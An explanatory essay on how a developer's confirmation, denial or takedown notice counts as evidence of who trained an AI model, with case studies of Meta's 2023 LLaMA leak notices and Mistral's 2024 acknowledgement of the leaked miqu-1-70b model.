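# What a developer's confirmation, denial or silence shows about who made an AI model

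## How a developer's statement counts as evidence of who made a model

Attributing an AI model means judging which developer trained it. Usually nobody needs to do this, because the developer's name is on the product. When a model appears with no name, or with a name that people have reason to doubt, journalists and researchers tend to ask the firm they suspect. The firm's answer is evidence, but a yes can nearly settle the question or count for almost nothing, depending on what the firm would gain or lose by a false answer and on whether the person who gave it was in a position to know.

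A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. After that, anyone who has the file can run, copy and change the model without the developer's help. Some developers keep the file private and sell access over the internet. Others publish it, often on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and then have little control over it. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes remove a published model's guardrails. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the platform held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", meaning that somebody had removed the safety filters. A model can be passed on and renamed several times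 before anyone asks who originally made it.

Models become public without a named developer in two main ways. In a leak, somebody with access (an employee, a customer, an intruder) posts a file that the developer did not mean to publish. Sometimes the file is only a checkpoint, a copy saved at one point in training, which may behave differently from any model the developer sold. In an anonymous preview, the developer offers a model to the public but withholds its name for a time. Outsiders trying to check who made the model can examine the weights after a leak, but during a preview they can usually only send the model text and read its replies.

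### Three claims that sound alike

"We trained it", "we own it" and "it derives from our model" are different claims, and treating them as one causes much confusion. "We trained it" means that the firm's staff ran the process that fixed the weights. "We own it" means that the firm holds the legal rights to the model. A company can own a model that a contractor trained, or train one for a customer who keeps the rights.

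"It derives from our model" means that somebody else did the last stage of the work, starting from the firm's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists the usual ways of doing this: fine-tuning (further training on new material), pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantization (storing the numbers less precisely) and merging with other models. It defines two models as related if they inherit weights from a common ancestor. Distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating another model's outputs, does not count if the new model starts from fresh weights, however good the imitation. In everyday speech, "copying" a model can mean either reusing its weights or distilling it, so a firm accused of copying a rival's model may truthfully deny one while having done the other.

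Even the question "Is this your model?" can be too imprecise. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes models of independent origin from models in the same series (one developer, one training recipe, different sizes) and from models that share a base, which started as the same trained model and then diverged. A firm could truthfully say that a leaked file is not its 7-billion-weight model when the file is the 3-billion-weight model from the same series.

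Who trained a model is also a separate question from who posted it. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, makes a similar distinction between whether a trace came from a particular source and whether a particular person did the act that left it there. A developer that confirms a leaked model as its own has answered only the question of who trained it.

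A developer can confirm that it made a model, deny it outright, or deny it in part, for instance by saying that a file is not its current product, which leaves open that the file is an old or unfinished one. It can also send the hosting website a takedown notice, a rights holder's formal demand to remove material, usually made in the US under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Such a notice implies that the developer owns the material, and readers often take it to mean that the developer trained the model, though the developer may not have said so. A refusal to comment at least shows that someone received the question and chose not to answer it, whereas the lack of any reply may mean only that nobody read the email.

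### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio as a standard measure of how much an observation should count. It is the probability of the observation if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. The ratio can take any value from zero upwards. At 1, the observation doesn't help decide between the two propositions, because it is equally likely under both.

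For a developer's statement, the two propositions are "this firm trained the model" and "somebody else did". Bayes' theorem, the basic rule for revising probabilities, then gives the effect of the statement:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks it 60% likely that a certain firm trained an unidentified model, based on the style of the model's answers and some rumours. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The firm sells access to its models and would find a leak embarrassing. If the model is the firm's, the firm might confirm with probability 0.3, deny with probability 0.2 and otherwise stay silent. If the model is not the firm's, the probability of a confirmation is very low, about 0.001, and a denial is fairly likely. The table gives these invented figures and what follows from them.

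| What the firm does | Probability if the model is the firm's | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is the firm's, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | 0.3 | 0.001 | 300 | 99.8% |
| Denies | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Stays silent | 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.83 | 56% |

In a thousand such cases, the firm would have trained the model in 600 and would confirm it in 180 of those. In the other 400 it would confirm, on average, in fewer than one, so nearly every confirmation is true. Of the 280 denials, 120 would come from firms that trained the model and 160 from firms that did not, so a denial lowers the observer's estimate only from 60% to 43%. Silence barely changes the estimate, because on these figures the firm usually stays quiet whether or not it trained the model.

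A ratio of 300 multiplies the starting odds by 300, so the resulting odds are not necessarily 300 to 1. The Forensic Science Regulator warns expert witnesses about this mistake, which it calls the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. A statement can be far more probable under one proposition than under another, even if the first proposition is not the more probable of the two. If the observer had started at 1%, because the firm was one of a hundred equally plausible candidates, the same confirmation would have raised the probability only to about 75%.

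If the firm is instead a small company looking for investors, the mystery model is excellent, and nobody else has claimed it, then claiming the model would bring the company attention and perhaps money. The company will be quicker to confirm a model it made, and much more tempted to claim one it didn't. These figures are again invented, and the starting probability is still 60%.

| What the firm does | Probability if the model is the firm's | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is the firm's, afterwards |
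|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 82% |
| Denies | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 20% |
| Stays silent | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 51% |

The confirmation is now much weaker evidence, because the chance that it is wrong has risen from about 1 in 450 to nearly 1 in 5. The denial is much stronger, because it comes from a firm with every reason to claim the model. In both tables, the persuasive answer is the one that hurts the speaker. Courts use the same idea, called a statement against interest, when deciding which statements to admit as evidence. It also explains why so many people believed the French developer Mistral in 2024 when it acknowledged that the anonymous model miqu-1-70b was a leaked model of its own.

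The result of a confirmation in the first table depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand chance of a false confirmation. If that chance rises to one in a hundred and everything else stays the same, the observer's probability after a confirmation is about 98%. It falls to 82% if the chance is one in ten, and to 60% if it is three in ten, which is the same as before the confirmation. Nobody has a good way to measure this chance, because developers do not face the question often enough to build up a record.

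Forensic scientists have the same trouble settling on a likelihood ratio, even with far better data. *Probability and Likelihood Ratios*, a short guide for court officers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that a likelihood ratio has no true or correct value. It cites an exercise in which participants analysed the same two DNA mixtures with the same statistical model and got ratios up to 12 orders of magnitude apart because they interpreted the data differently. The Forensic Science Regulator wants experts who rely on unstructured experience to describe the strength of their evidence in words and to disclose that they have only experience to go on. By that standard, nobody should attach a number to a real press statement. The arithmetic is still useful for showing which assumption a conclusion depends on and for spotting strong conclusions drawn from weak assumptions.

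### Cheap talk and costly statements

Economists' theory of cheap talk explains why the same words deserve belief from one speaker and not from another. A statement is cheap talk when all its consequences come from how listeners respond. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why such talk often has value, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who does not.

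In the first version of the story, a demanding job is worth 2 to Sally if her ability is high and 0 if it is low, while an easy job is worth 0 to her if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. The employer also wants her in the demanding job only if her ability is high. Sally tells the truth, and the employer can believe her, because a lie would get her the job she likes less. Farrell and Rabin then change one number, making the demanding job worth 2 to Sally even if her ability is low, because it now pays better. She will now claim high ability whether or not she has it. The probability of hearing "my ability is high" is therefore the same whether her ability is high or low, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the employer learns nothing.

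Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. Full honesty is possible where the speaker's and listener's interests coincide, and talk conveys no information where they are strictly opposed. Most real cases fall between these two. In the classic treatment, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a speaker knows a value on a scale and talks to a listener who will act on what they hear. When their interests partly conflict, the speaker reveals only which stretch of the scale the value lies in, and the talk is more informative the closer their preferences are. Farrell and Rabin explain the intuition with a speaker who wants the listener to believe a figure slightly higher than the truth. Precise claims then aren't credible, because if the listener subtracts a fixed amount, the speaker just adds it back. Vague claims can still be credible, because when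 the only choices are "low" and "high", saying "high" may exaggerate more than the speaker wants.

Something similar may happen when a firm has to say how recent a leaked model is. The firm would like customers and rivals to think the model is older than it is, though not absurdly old. A vague statement such as "an early version" might therefore be better evidence than a precise date.

In this theory, ignoring all cheap talk is always consistent with rationality. A speaker whom nobody listens to has no reason to make sense, which in turn gives nobody a reason to listen. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd as a description of people who share a language. In their view, listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They add that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. This gives some reason to trust what people say, but the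 finding is about individuals, and it would be rash to extend it to a statement that several departments of a company have edited.

A statement is more than cheap talk when lying itself leaves the speaker worse off. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a lying cost to Crawford and Sobel's model and varies its size. When the cost is zero, the model is pure cheap talk, and as it grows very large, speakers come close to telling the truth. In between, nearly all speakers exaggerate, and listeners expect this and discount their claims. Kartik's example is a stockbroker's analyst who recommends shares in a company that the broker is helping to raise money. Lying costs can come from later checks and the penalties that follow, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

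In a yes-or-no case like attribution, the idea reduces to a comparison. A false claim pays when

gain from being believed > (chance of exposure × loss if exposed) + cost of faking the evidence

A hypothetical firm would gain $10 million by claiming someone else's model as its own and lose $50 million if caught. If faking the claim costs nothing, the lie pays only while the chance of exposure is below 20%. A loss that almost certainly won't happen deters nobody, so the size of the penalty is a poor guide to honesty. Whether anyone else can check the claim matters at least as much.

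Outsiders who have both models' weights can test whether the models are related without relying on anyone's statement. On small models of known ancestry, Thakur and Khoury separated altered copies from independently trained and distilled models without an error. On more than 110 pairs of public models, Chen and colleagues found a clear ranking from unrelated pairs, to pairs from the same series, to pairs that share a base model. Such a test requires the suspected developer's own weights, which a closed developer does not publish. Thakur and Khoury's score is also the same in both directions, so dates or other records are needed to decide which model came first.

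This makes false denials safer than false claims, at least for developers that keep their weights secret. The real developer has the original file and training records and could expose a false claim, while a firm that denies its own model mostly risks exposure by its own staff. That is why the imaginary closed firm in the first table denies its own model one time in five but claims another developer's only one time in a thousand. A firm that publishes its weights would find it harder to deny a model because the material needed to check is already public.

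### Who is speaking, and what they could know

The discussion so far has treated the firm as a single person who knows the truth. Actual statements come from particular people, and it matters both whether they have the authority to speak for the firm and whether they know who made the model. Someone may meet only one of these conditions.

Chief executives have the most authority and can ask anyone at the company. A false statement also does them more harm, since investors and customers will remember who made it. But they usually did not train the model themselves, and one who posts a reply within the hour may be repeating a guess. A press office also has authority, but its knowledge is second-hand. A lawyer has normally reviewed its wording, so it is worth reading closely for what it leaves out. A law firm or contractor that sends takedown notices for a client may have authority for that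 task alone, and may have acted only on a matching file name. An employee who worked on the training run could know more than any of them but have no authority. If that employee posts under a pseudonym, readers cannot be sure that the person works there.

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker may not know who made the model. Someone who does not know will say the same thing whether or not the model is the firm's, so their words have a likelihood ratio of 1. In the closed-firm example, if the press officer has not checked half the time, and then denies by habit at the same 0.4 rate as a firm that had nothing to do with the model, the probability of a denial when the model is the firm's rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The denial then lowers the observer's probability from 60% to 53%, instead of to 43%. A second statement also adds very little when it has the same source as the first, such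 as when the chief executive and the press office both rely on one internal memo.

A developer that investigates can find out a good deal about whether a model is its own, often more than any outsider can. The quickest check is to compare a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the hashes of the firm's own files. A match is close to conclusive, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence because, as Thakur and Khoury point out, any change to the weights breaks the match, and people who repost models often change them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes more thorough tests of whether another model was trained independently of the developer's own. These require the developer's training data, which it may be unwilling to release for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors, but it can run the tests in private. They also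 require either a lot of text from the suspect model or the retraining of a whole collection of models, so a firm that denies making a model on the day it appears has probably not run them.

The wording of a denial can show what kind of check the developer made. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts that "I found none of the material" is a fact, while "None of the material was present" is not necessarily one. "We compared the file with our saved checkpoints and found no match" also reports what the speaker did, so readers can see what the firm might have missed, such as a checkpoint it no longer keeps. "This is not our model" is a broader claim, and the speaker may have made it without checking anything.

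## Meta's takedown notices for the leaked LLaMA weights, 2023

The language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, had announced the model under its own name the month before, and the leaked files carried that name. Meta never plainly confirmed that the files were genuine, but a contractor acting for it sent the code-sharing site GitHub a formal takedown notice. Because it was known from the start who made the model, the case helps separate what such a notice contains from what readers tend to add to it.

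### The leak and Meta's first response

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta began offering it to researchers on 24 February, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Meta decided applications case by case and barred commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent on the message board 4chan, which let anyone download the files from other users. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates the post to a Friday, which was 3 March, while Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that a user called "llamanon" posted it on the Thursday. Somebody also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page.

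In *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Cox quoted at length from the prepared statement Meta gave reporters. The spokesperson wrote that Meta had shared the model for research, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and that the company still believed in its release strategy. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) also reported that Meta would continue its open research practices. In literal terms, the spokesperson admitted only that people had tried to get around the rules, and did not mention 4chan or any file. The statement supports little more than Cox's description, that Meta "did not deny" the leak. The lack of a denial is still some evidence that the leak was real, because a company that believed the torrent was a hoax could easily have said so and would have been glad to.

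Within days Meta was also asking websites to remove copies. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted a staff message about one such request, which concerned a "published model". Cox thought the message came from GitHub, but Delangue's position suggests it came from Hugging Face, and the phrase fits a site for sharing models better. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that both sites hosted copies and that Meta sent takedown requests.

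### The notice of 20 March, clause by clause

A mirror of GitHub's public archive preserves one request in full, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak. The sender begins by saying that "we have received information leading us to believe" that GitHub is hosting Meta's property or facilitating its "downloading and/or streaming", but does not say what the information was or whether anyone had opened a file. The references to streaming and, later, to permission to "exhibit" the material suggest a form letter written for films or music. The message Delangue posted earlier in the month used the same phrases ("Meta Properties", "improper/unauthorized use"), so Meta's requests probably shared a template.

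The sender identifies the copyrighted work by the name LLaMA and a link to Meta's February announcement. The sender gives no file name, file size or hash, and doesn't say whether the claim covers the weights, the accompanying code or both. For the infringing material, the sender gives the address of one repository (an online project folder), llama-dl, which belonged to a user named shawwn.

The next sentence switches from "we" to "I". The writer claims to have reviewed a "representative number" of forks, which are copies of the repository in other users' accounts, and to believe that all or most of them infringe as much as the original. The wording is almost identical to a sentence in GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, meant for senders who face more than 100 repositories and cannot review them all. Because of that sentence, GitHub processed the notice against the whole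 network of 403 repositories. The sender did not say how many of the 402 forks they had looked at, and GitHub does not investigate forks itself under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*. The figure of 403 therefore reflects the project's popularity and is not additional evidence about the model.

The sender then makes two legal statements. The first declares a "good faith belief" that neither the copyright owner, its agent nor the law authorises the use. GitHub asks senders to add that they have considered fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence, but this sender left that out. The second states that the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner of an exclusive right. The oath in Meta's notice covers only the authority to act, whereas GitHub's suggested wording puts the oath first, so that it also covers accuracy.

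The letter's signature block names OpSec Online LLC "on behalf of" Meta Platforms, with the individual's name removed. No Meta employee signed it. The only sworn statement in the letter was that OpSec had permission to send it.

### What the repository contained

An early copy of shawwn's *llama-dl* repository (2023) contains two files: a page of explanation and a short script. The script downloaded the weights from somewhere else. In a later version, which also describes only a download tool, shawwn recorded the size of the full set as 219 gigabytes.

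At first, the script fetched the weights from Meta itself. The user shawwn, an independent AI researcher named Shawn Presser, told The Verge in 2023 about finding a working private download link among the files that had already arrived while waiting for the slow torrent to finish. Meta had sent the link to the person who leaked the model, who had apparently included it by accident. Meta shut the link within two hours of Presser's announcement. Presser then copied the weights to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare and changed the script to download them from there. A fork made in those first hours and never updated would have contained a script that no longer fetched anything.

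OpSec's notice cannot authenticate a model file, because there was none at the address it gave. It shows at most that the sender believed the script led to Meta's model. OpSec could have sent the same notice if somebody had corrupted the Cloudflare copy or replaced it with a different model.

Much better evidence that the leaked files were Meta's, which didn't depend on a statement from the company, had already appeared in the script's first hours. Shawn Presser (shawwn) downloaded the files through Meta's link, then opened the 4chan torrent and pointed it at them. The torrent software began sharing them immediately. The software checks each piece of a file against a hash listed in the torrent and shares only the pieces that match, so the files on Meta's server and the files from 4chan were identical. This is Presser's own account, but anyone could have repeated the test while the link worked,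 and approved researchers could compare the torrent with their own copies at any time. ZME Science's *Facebook’s GPT rival was leaked. Of course it made it to 4chan*, citing The Verge, reported that several computer scientists had confirmed the leak.

The link was also possible evidence of who posted the files, a separate question from who made the model. Presser thought Meta had created a different link for each approved applicant and could find the leaker by checking its list.

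### What a sender swears to, and what a false notice costs

The law behind the notice is section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. It protects a website from paying damages for what its users upload if the site removes material promptly after a proper notice and meets other conditions. Under section 512(c)(3), a proper notice must identify the copyrighted work, give the location of the material, and include a signature, contact details and the two legal statements that OpSec made. A user who objects can send a counter-notice under section 512(g), but must swear to a different kind of statement than the sender of the notice does.

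| Statement | Who makes it | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| The sender may act for the owner of an exclusive right | Sender of the notice | Under penalty of perjury |
| The information in the notice is accurate | Sender of the notice | Stated, but outside the oath |
| Nobody with the right to do so has authorised the use | Sender of the notice | Good-faith belief |
| The site removed the material because of a mistake or misidentification | User, in a counter-notice | Good-faith belief, under penalty of perjury |

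So only the user swears to the substance of the dispute, since the sender's oath covers just their permission to complain. Nothing on the list concerns who created the work.

The website's response adds no evidence either. GitHub says that a single infringement claim can carry damages of up to $150,000, and that it does little more than check whether a notice meets the formal requirements. The legal explainer *Does a DMCA takedown mean the material taken down was infringing?* says that websites in general avoid the risk of damages by following the procedure, whether or not they would have been liable.

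Section 512(f) is supposed to deter false notices by making anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing, in a way that matters to the outcome, pay the damages and legal fees of those harmed when a site relies on the claim. The leading case, the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp*, decided in its final form in 2016, concerned a home video of a small child dancing to a Prince song. The court required senders to consider fair use before sending a notice. But it judged senders by what they actually believed, however unreasonable, so an honest mistake does not create liability under this section. *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists one qualification, that a court may treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. Judge M. Smith, dissenting in part, would have also held senders liable when they know that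 they do not know whether their claim is true. The majority did not adopt that rule, which would cover an agent who signs without checking.

The court also allowed victims to seek nominal damages, a token sum, without proving a financial loss. This makes it easier to sue but does little to deter a large company. The chance that the sender of a false notice will have to pay is usually small, as is the amount, and for a careless sender both are close to zero. Notices about models are probably accurate most of the time anyway, because a developer has little to gain from removing a model it has no connection to.

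### Whether anyone holds copyright in weights

Under section 512(g), the site must normally restore the material 10 to 14 business days after it receives a counter-notice, unless the sender of the takedown notice first tells the site that they have sued the user. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, shawwn sent GitHub a counter-notice arguing that the content did not qualify for copyright protection. GitHub restored it, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. Plagiarism Today describes the content as some of the model's "specifications", but the surviving copies show a download script.

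The objection was serious. Copyright protects things that people write, compose or draw, and Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, notes that no individual writes a model's weights, which an automated training process produces. People choose the data and the design, but it is hard to say whether those choices make anyone the author of the weights. The European Union has a separate right for databases, which covers collections arranged systematically or methodically. Sousa e Silva doubts that weights clearly meet this test. Software can find any number in the file, but the number means nothing to a human reader. However, the EU's top court has read "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map.

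Practising lawyers mostly look beyond copyright to protect weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) assigns a model's code to copyright and its weights to trade secrecy, which is a poor fit for a file that thousands of strangers have already downloaded. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that contracts are the last real defence, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta has still kept asserting ownership. Its later *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* refers to "Meta's ownership of Llama Materials", but this is Meta's own wording and does not show that a court would agree.

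In a different dispute, a federal judge in November 2023 rejected as "nonsensical" the idea that the LLaMA models were themselves adaptations of the plaintiffs' books (quoted in Willison, 2023). That dispute was about whether authors had a claim over the models, so the remark leaves open whether Meta has one.

The copyright dispute matters little for attribution. If a court ruled that nobody can own weights, OpSec's notice would have been legally wrong, but Meta would still have trained LLaMA. Presser's objection did not address the model's origin, and both surviving versions of the repository call LLaMA Facebook's model. Meta's decision not to sue was not a retraction either. A lawsuit would have risked a ruling against copyright in weights, and winning would only have removed a script while the torrent stayed up. Meta later released its models much more freely anyway.

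### How far a notice supports the claim that a model is the sender's

How much a takedown notice adds to the evidence depends on what the sender looked at. GitHub asks senders to have a trained professional evaluate every notice. It also warns those who hire outside agents to make sure the agents don't use bots, because bulk complaints are often invalid. Notices can still go out in bulk after human review. In the Lenz case, a Universal employee watched the dancing video and then added it to a notice that listed more than 200 videos.

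Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent searches a website for a model's name and reports 90 of every 100 pages that offer the real model. If the agent first checks the files against the developer's originals, and wrongly reports only 1 in 100 of the other pages, a notice has a likelihood ratio of 90. An observer who thought it 50% likely that a page offered the real model would then think it about 99% likely. If the agent checks only the names and reports 60 in 100 of the other pages, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the observer ends at 60%. The two notices could have identical wording, and OpSec's letter doesn't show which kind of agent sent it. OpSec named a single repository and claimed to have reviewed some forks, which suggests at least some human attention, though the claim about forks was a stock sentence.

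A firm can honestly send a takedown notice for a model it did not train, such as one that someone else fine-tuned from the firm's weights, or for a page that combines the firm's code with someone else's model.

Meta's notice hardly changed anyone's view of where the weights came from, because the announcement, the matching files and the working link to Meta's own server had put their origin beyond reasonable doubt two weeks earlier. A notice about a model of unknown origin would be a harder test of how much such notices show.

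### The price of asking for removal

A developer cannot use this procedure privately. The sender must identify the work, and GitHub suggests that the owner of an unpublished work describe it and explain that it is proprietary. GitHub then publishes the notice, with personal details removed, and links to it where the content used to be. Journalists can read who sent the notice and what they claimed, although GitHub states that posting it implies no judgement on its merit. A copyright owner can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes a website identify the uploader. The request must include a copy of a notice, so a firm that wants to find its leaker this way must first claim the material.

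Meta revealed little by claiming LLaMA, since everyone knew who had made it, but the claim invited questions about how the model had got out. On 6 June 2023 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread, given how few protections it had built in. They asked Meta to say by 15 June how many researchers had received the weights, how it had vetted them and what it had done to track the model since, including "any DMCA takedown notices". *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) reproduces the letter but includes no reply from Meta.

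The choice is harder for a developer whose model has leaked without a name. A notice might remove one copy while showing everyone else that the remaining copies are worth having. The LLaMA torrent stayed available no matter how many repositories GitHub disabled. The developer could instead write privately to the uploader, but the uploader could publish the letter. Closing any download links on its own servers, as Meta did within hours, would require no public claim. Mistral decided against demanding removal when one of its models leaked in 2024, but Anthropic sent notices over leaked source code in 2026.

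A notice from such a developer is stronger evidence than Meta's was, provided that the sender has checked the file, because the developer gives up its deniability by sending it. The absence of a notice is much weaker evidence. A firm that did not train the model has no reason to send one, but a firm that did may also stay silent if it reasonably decides that an unconfirmed rumour does less harm than a signed claim in a public archive.

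## Mistral's confirmation of the miqu-1-70b leak, 2024

The model miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face in late January 2024 without a developer's name. About three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged it in a three-sentence post as an old Mistral model that somebody at a customer had leaked. The post made at least six factual claims. Outsiders could properly check only two of them, but most people accepted them all.

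### Before Mistral spoke

VentureBeat dates the upload to about 28 January. A user called miqudev posted the files, and on the same day an anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to them. In a short description titled *miqu 70b*, miqudev called the model the "First model in the potential series" and recommended some settings, but did not say who had trained it.

The uploader's description listed the prompt format as "Mistral". A prompt format is the set of markers put around the user's text for a chat model, and developers often have their own. The name was another hint, and Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at the bank JP Morgan, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". The uploader supplied both hints and could have chosen them to make an ordinary model look like a leak.

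The model's quality was harder to fake. TechBriefly quotes a user called N8 Programs, who on 30 January reported a score of 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, second only to GPT-4. The score put miqu ahead of Mistral Medium, Mistral's best model at the time, which was sold only through the company's online service. Another user found miqu just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, according to a blog post from the software company Second State. Some users also thought that the two models gave similar answers, though miqu seemed weaker on harder problems. But on a set of German data-protection exams, miqu got 17 of 18 questions right, while Mixtral, which Mistral gave away free, got all 18.

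Several explanations fitted these clues. Some users thought that a customer or an employee had leaked Mistral Medium, or an earlier version of it. Others suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* gives the release of Mixtral as the reason. The company liked to release models by posting a bare torrent link, which the software developer Simon Willison called "a neat marketing trick" when Mistral did it with Mixtral in December 2023. In *Performance*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user suggested that miqu might be a merge of existing 70-billion-weight models that someone had "leaked" to attract attention. Somebody could also have trained a public model on Mistral Medium's answers, which would explain the resemblance without a leak.

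### Six claims in three sentences

Mensch replied on X on 31 January that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model that Mistral had trained and "distributed quite openly". Mensch wrote that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could start working quickly with a few customers. The pretraining, the long main stage of training, had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Mensch added that the company had made good progress since then.

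| Claim | Could outsiders check it? | Did anyone? | Which way Mistral's interest ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral trained the model | Only indirectly, because Mistral had published no version of it | Not directly | Both ways |
| Mistral retrained it from Llama 2 | Yes, by comparing the weights | Yes, in a paper from 2025 | Against saying so |
| The leaked copy was quantized | Yes, from the files | Yes, anyone who opened them | Slightly towards saying so |
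| The leaked copy carried a watermark | No, because Mistral did not explain how to detect it | No public check | Towards saying so |
| The model was old | Only within limits | No | Strongly towards saying so |
| A customer's employee leaked it | No | No | Towards saying so |

Many readers concluded from Mensch's post that miqu was Mistral Medium or an early version of it, though he had not mentioned Mistral Medium. The newsletter Smol AI ran the headline "Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint", and Second State wrote that many people saw the post as a subtle confirmation that miqu was Mistral Medium. A commenter on the discussion site Lemmy, keepthepace, noticed the omission and thought the post sounded "a bit like damage control". Miqu could have been both an early version of Mistral Medium and an old model retrained from Llama 2. Mistral had a commercial reason to leave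 the matter vague, because customers were paying for Mistral Medium and might have stopped if they thought they could download it.

The claim about quantization is true but proves little. Miqudev's repository, *miqu-1-70b*, holds files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. Seventy billion weights at the usual 16 bits each would take 140 gigabytes, so even the largest file has fewer than 6 bits per weight. Anyone could have worked this out before Mensch spoke, so he didn't need inside knowledge to say it. Reminding people that they had only a degraded copy helped Mistral a little.

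### The comparison with Llama 2

The claim about Llama 2 is the most useful one to test because it was unwelcome to Mistral and both models' weights were available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested it about a year after the leak. The method assumes that two models began training from separate sets of random numbers, and measures how badly their weights fit that assumption.

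Each layer of a language model contains thousands of internal units, each with its own row of weights. If the units are shuffled and their connections rearranged to match, the model gives exactly the same answers. There is therefore no reason for similar units to be in the same positions in two models trained from separate random starts. A model retrained from another keeps similar units in the same positions, because training changes each unit gradually without moving it.

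For each layer, Zhu and colleagues take the same table of weights from both models and calculate how similar every row in one is to every row in the other. They then find the one-to-one pairing of rows that gives the greatest total similarity. If a layer has *h* units, and unit *i* in one model pairs with unit *π(i)* in the other, they measure how well the two orders agree with a rank correlation:

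r = 1 − 6 × Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

*r* is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is random. They convert *r* into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this strong between independently trained models, and combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

They ran this test on Llama 2 70B and three other models with the same architecture.

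| Model compared with Llama 2 70B | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| miqu-1-70b | about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the floor of the computer's number format |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.571 |
| Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K | 0.539 |

The last two figures are as expected for unrelated models. The figure for miqu leaves no serious doubt that miqu and Llama 2 share an origin. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, so miqu must be the descendant.

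Besides the three comparisons, which alone would be little reason to trust a new method, Zhu and colleagues tested it on 21 smaller models whose ancestry was public. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2. This matters for miqu because Mensch described a substantial retraining, and a method that recognised only lightly altered copies might have missed the connection.

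Because miqudev had posted only quantized files, other users converted them back into the format that researchers normally work with. Zhu and colleagues call the file they used miqu-1-70b-pytorch, which is the name of a conversion by a user called alpindale. Another user, 152334H, offered a rival conversion, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, with the tables of weights "rotated less wrongly" than alpindale's. But a faulty conversion is much more likely to hide a match than to create one, since it could hardly put thousands of units into Llama 2's order by accident.

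The result rules out the idea that somebody trained miqu from scratch or distilled Mistral Medium into a model with fresh weights, which the test would treat as independent. It doesn't rule out the theory that somebody merged existing models to get attention. Most of the 70-billion-weight models that hobbyists were merging at the time were versions of Llama 2, so a merge of them would also match Llama 2. So would a copy of Llama 2 trained on Mistral Medium's answers. Zhu and colleagues call miqu a Mistral model, but they cite Mensch for this, so their paper is not a second source on who did the retraining.

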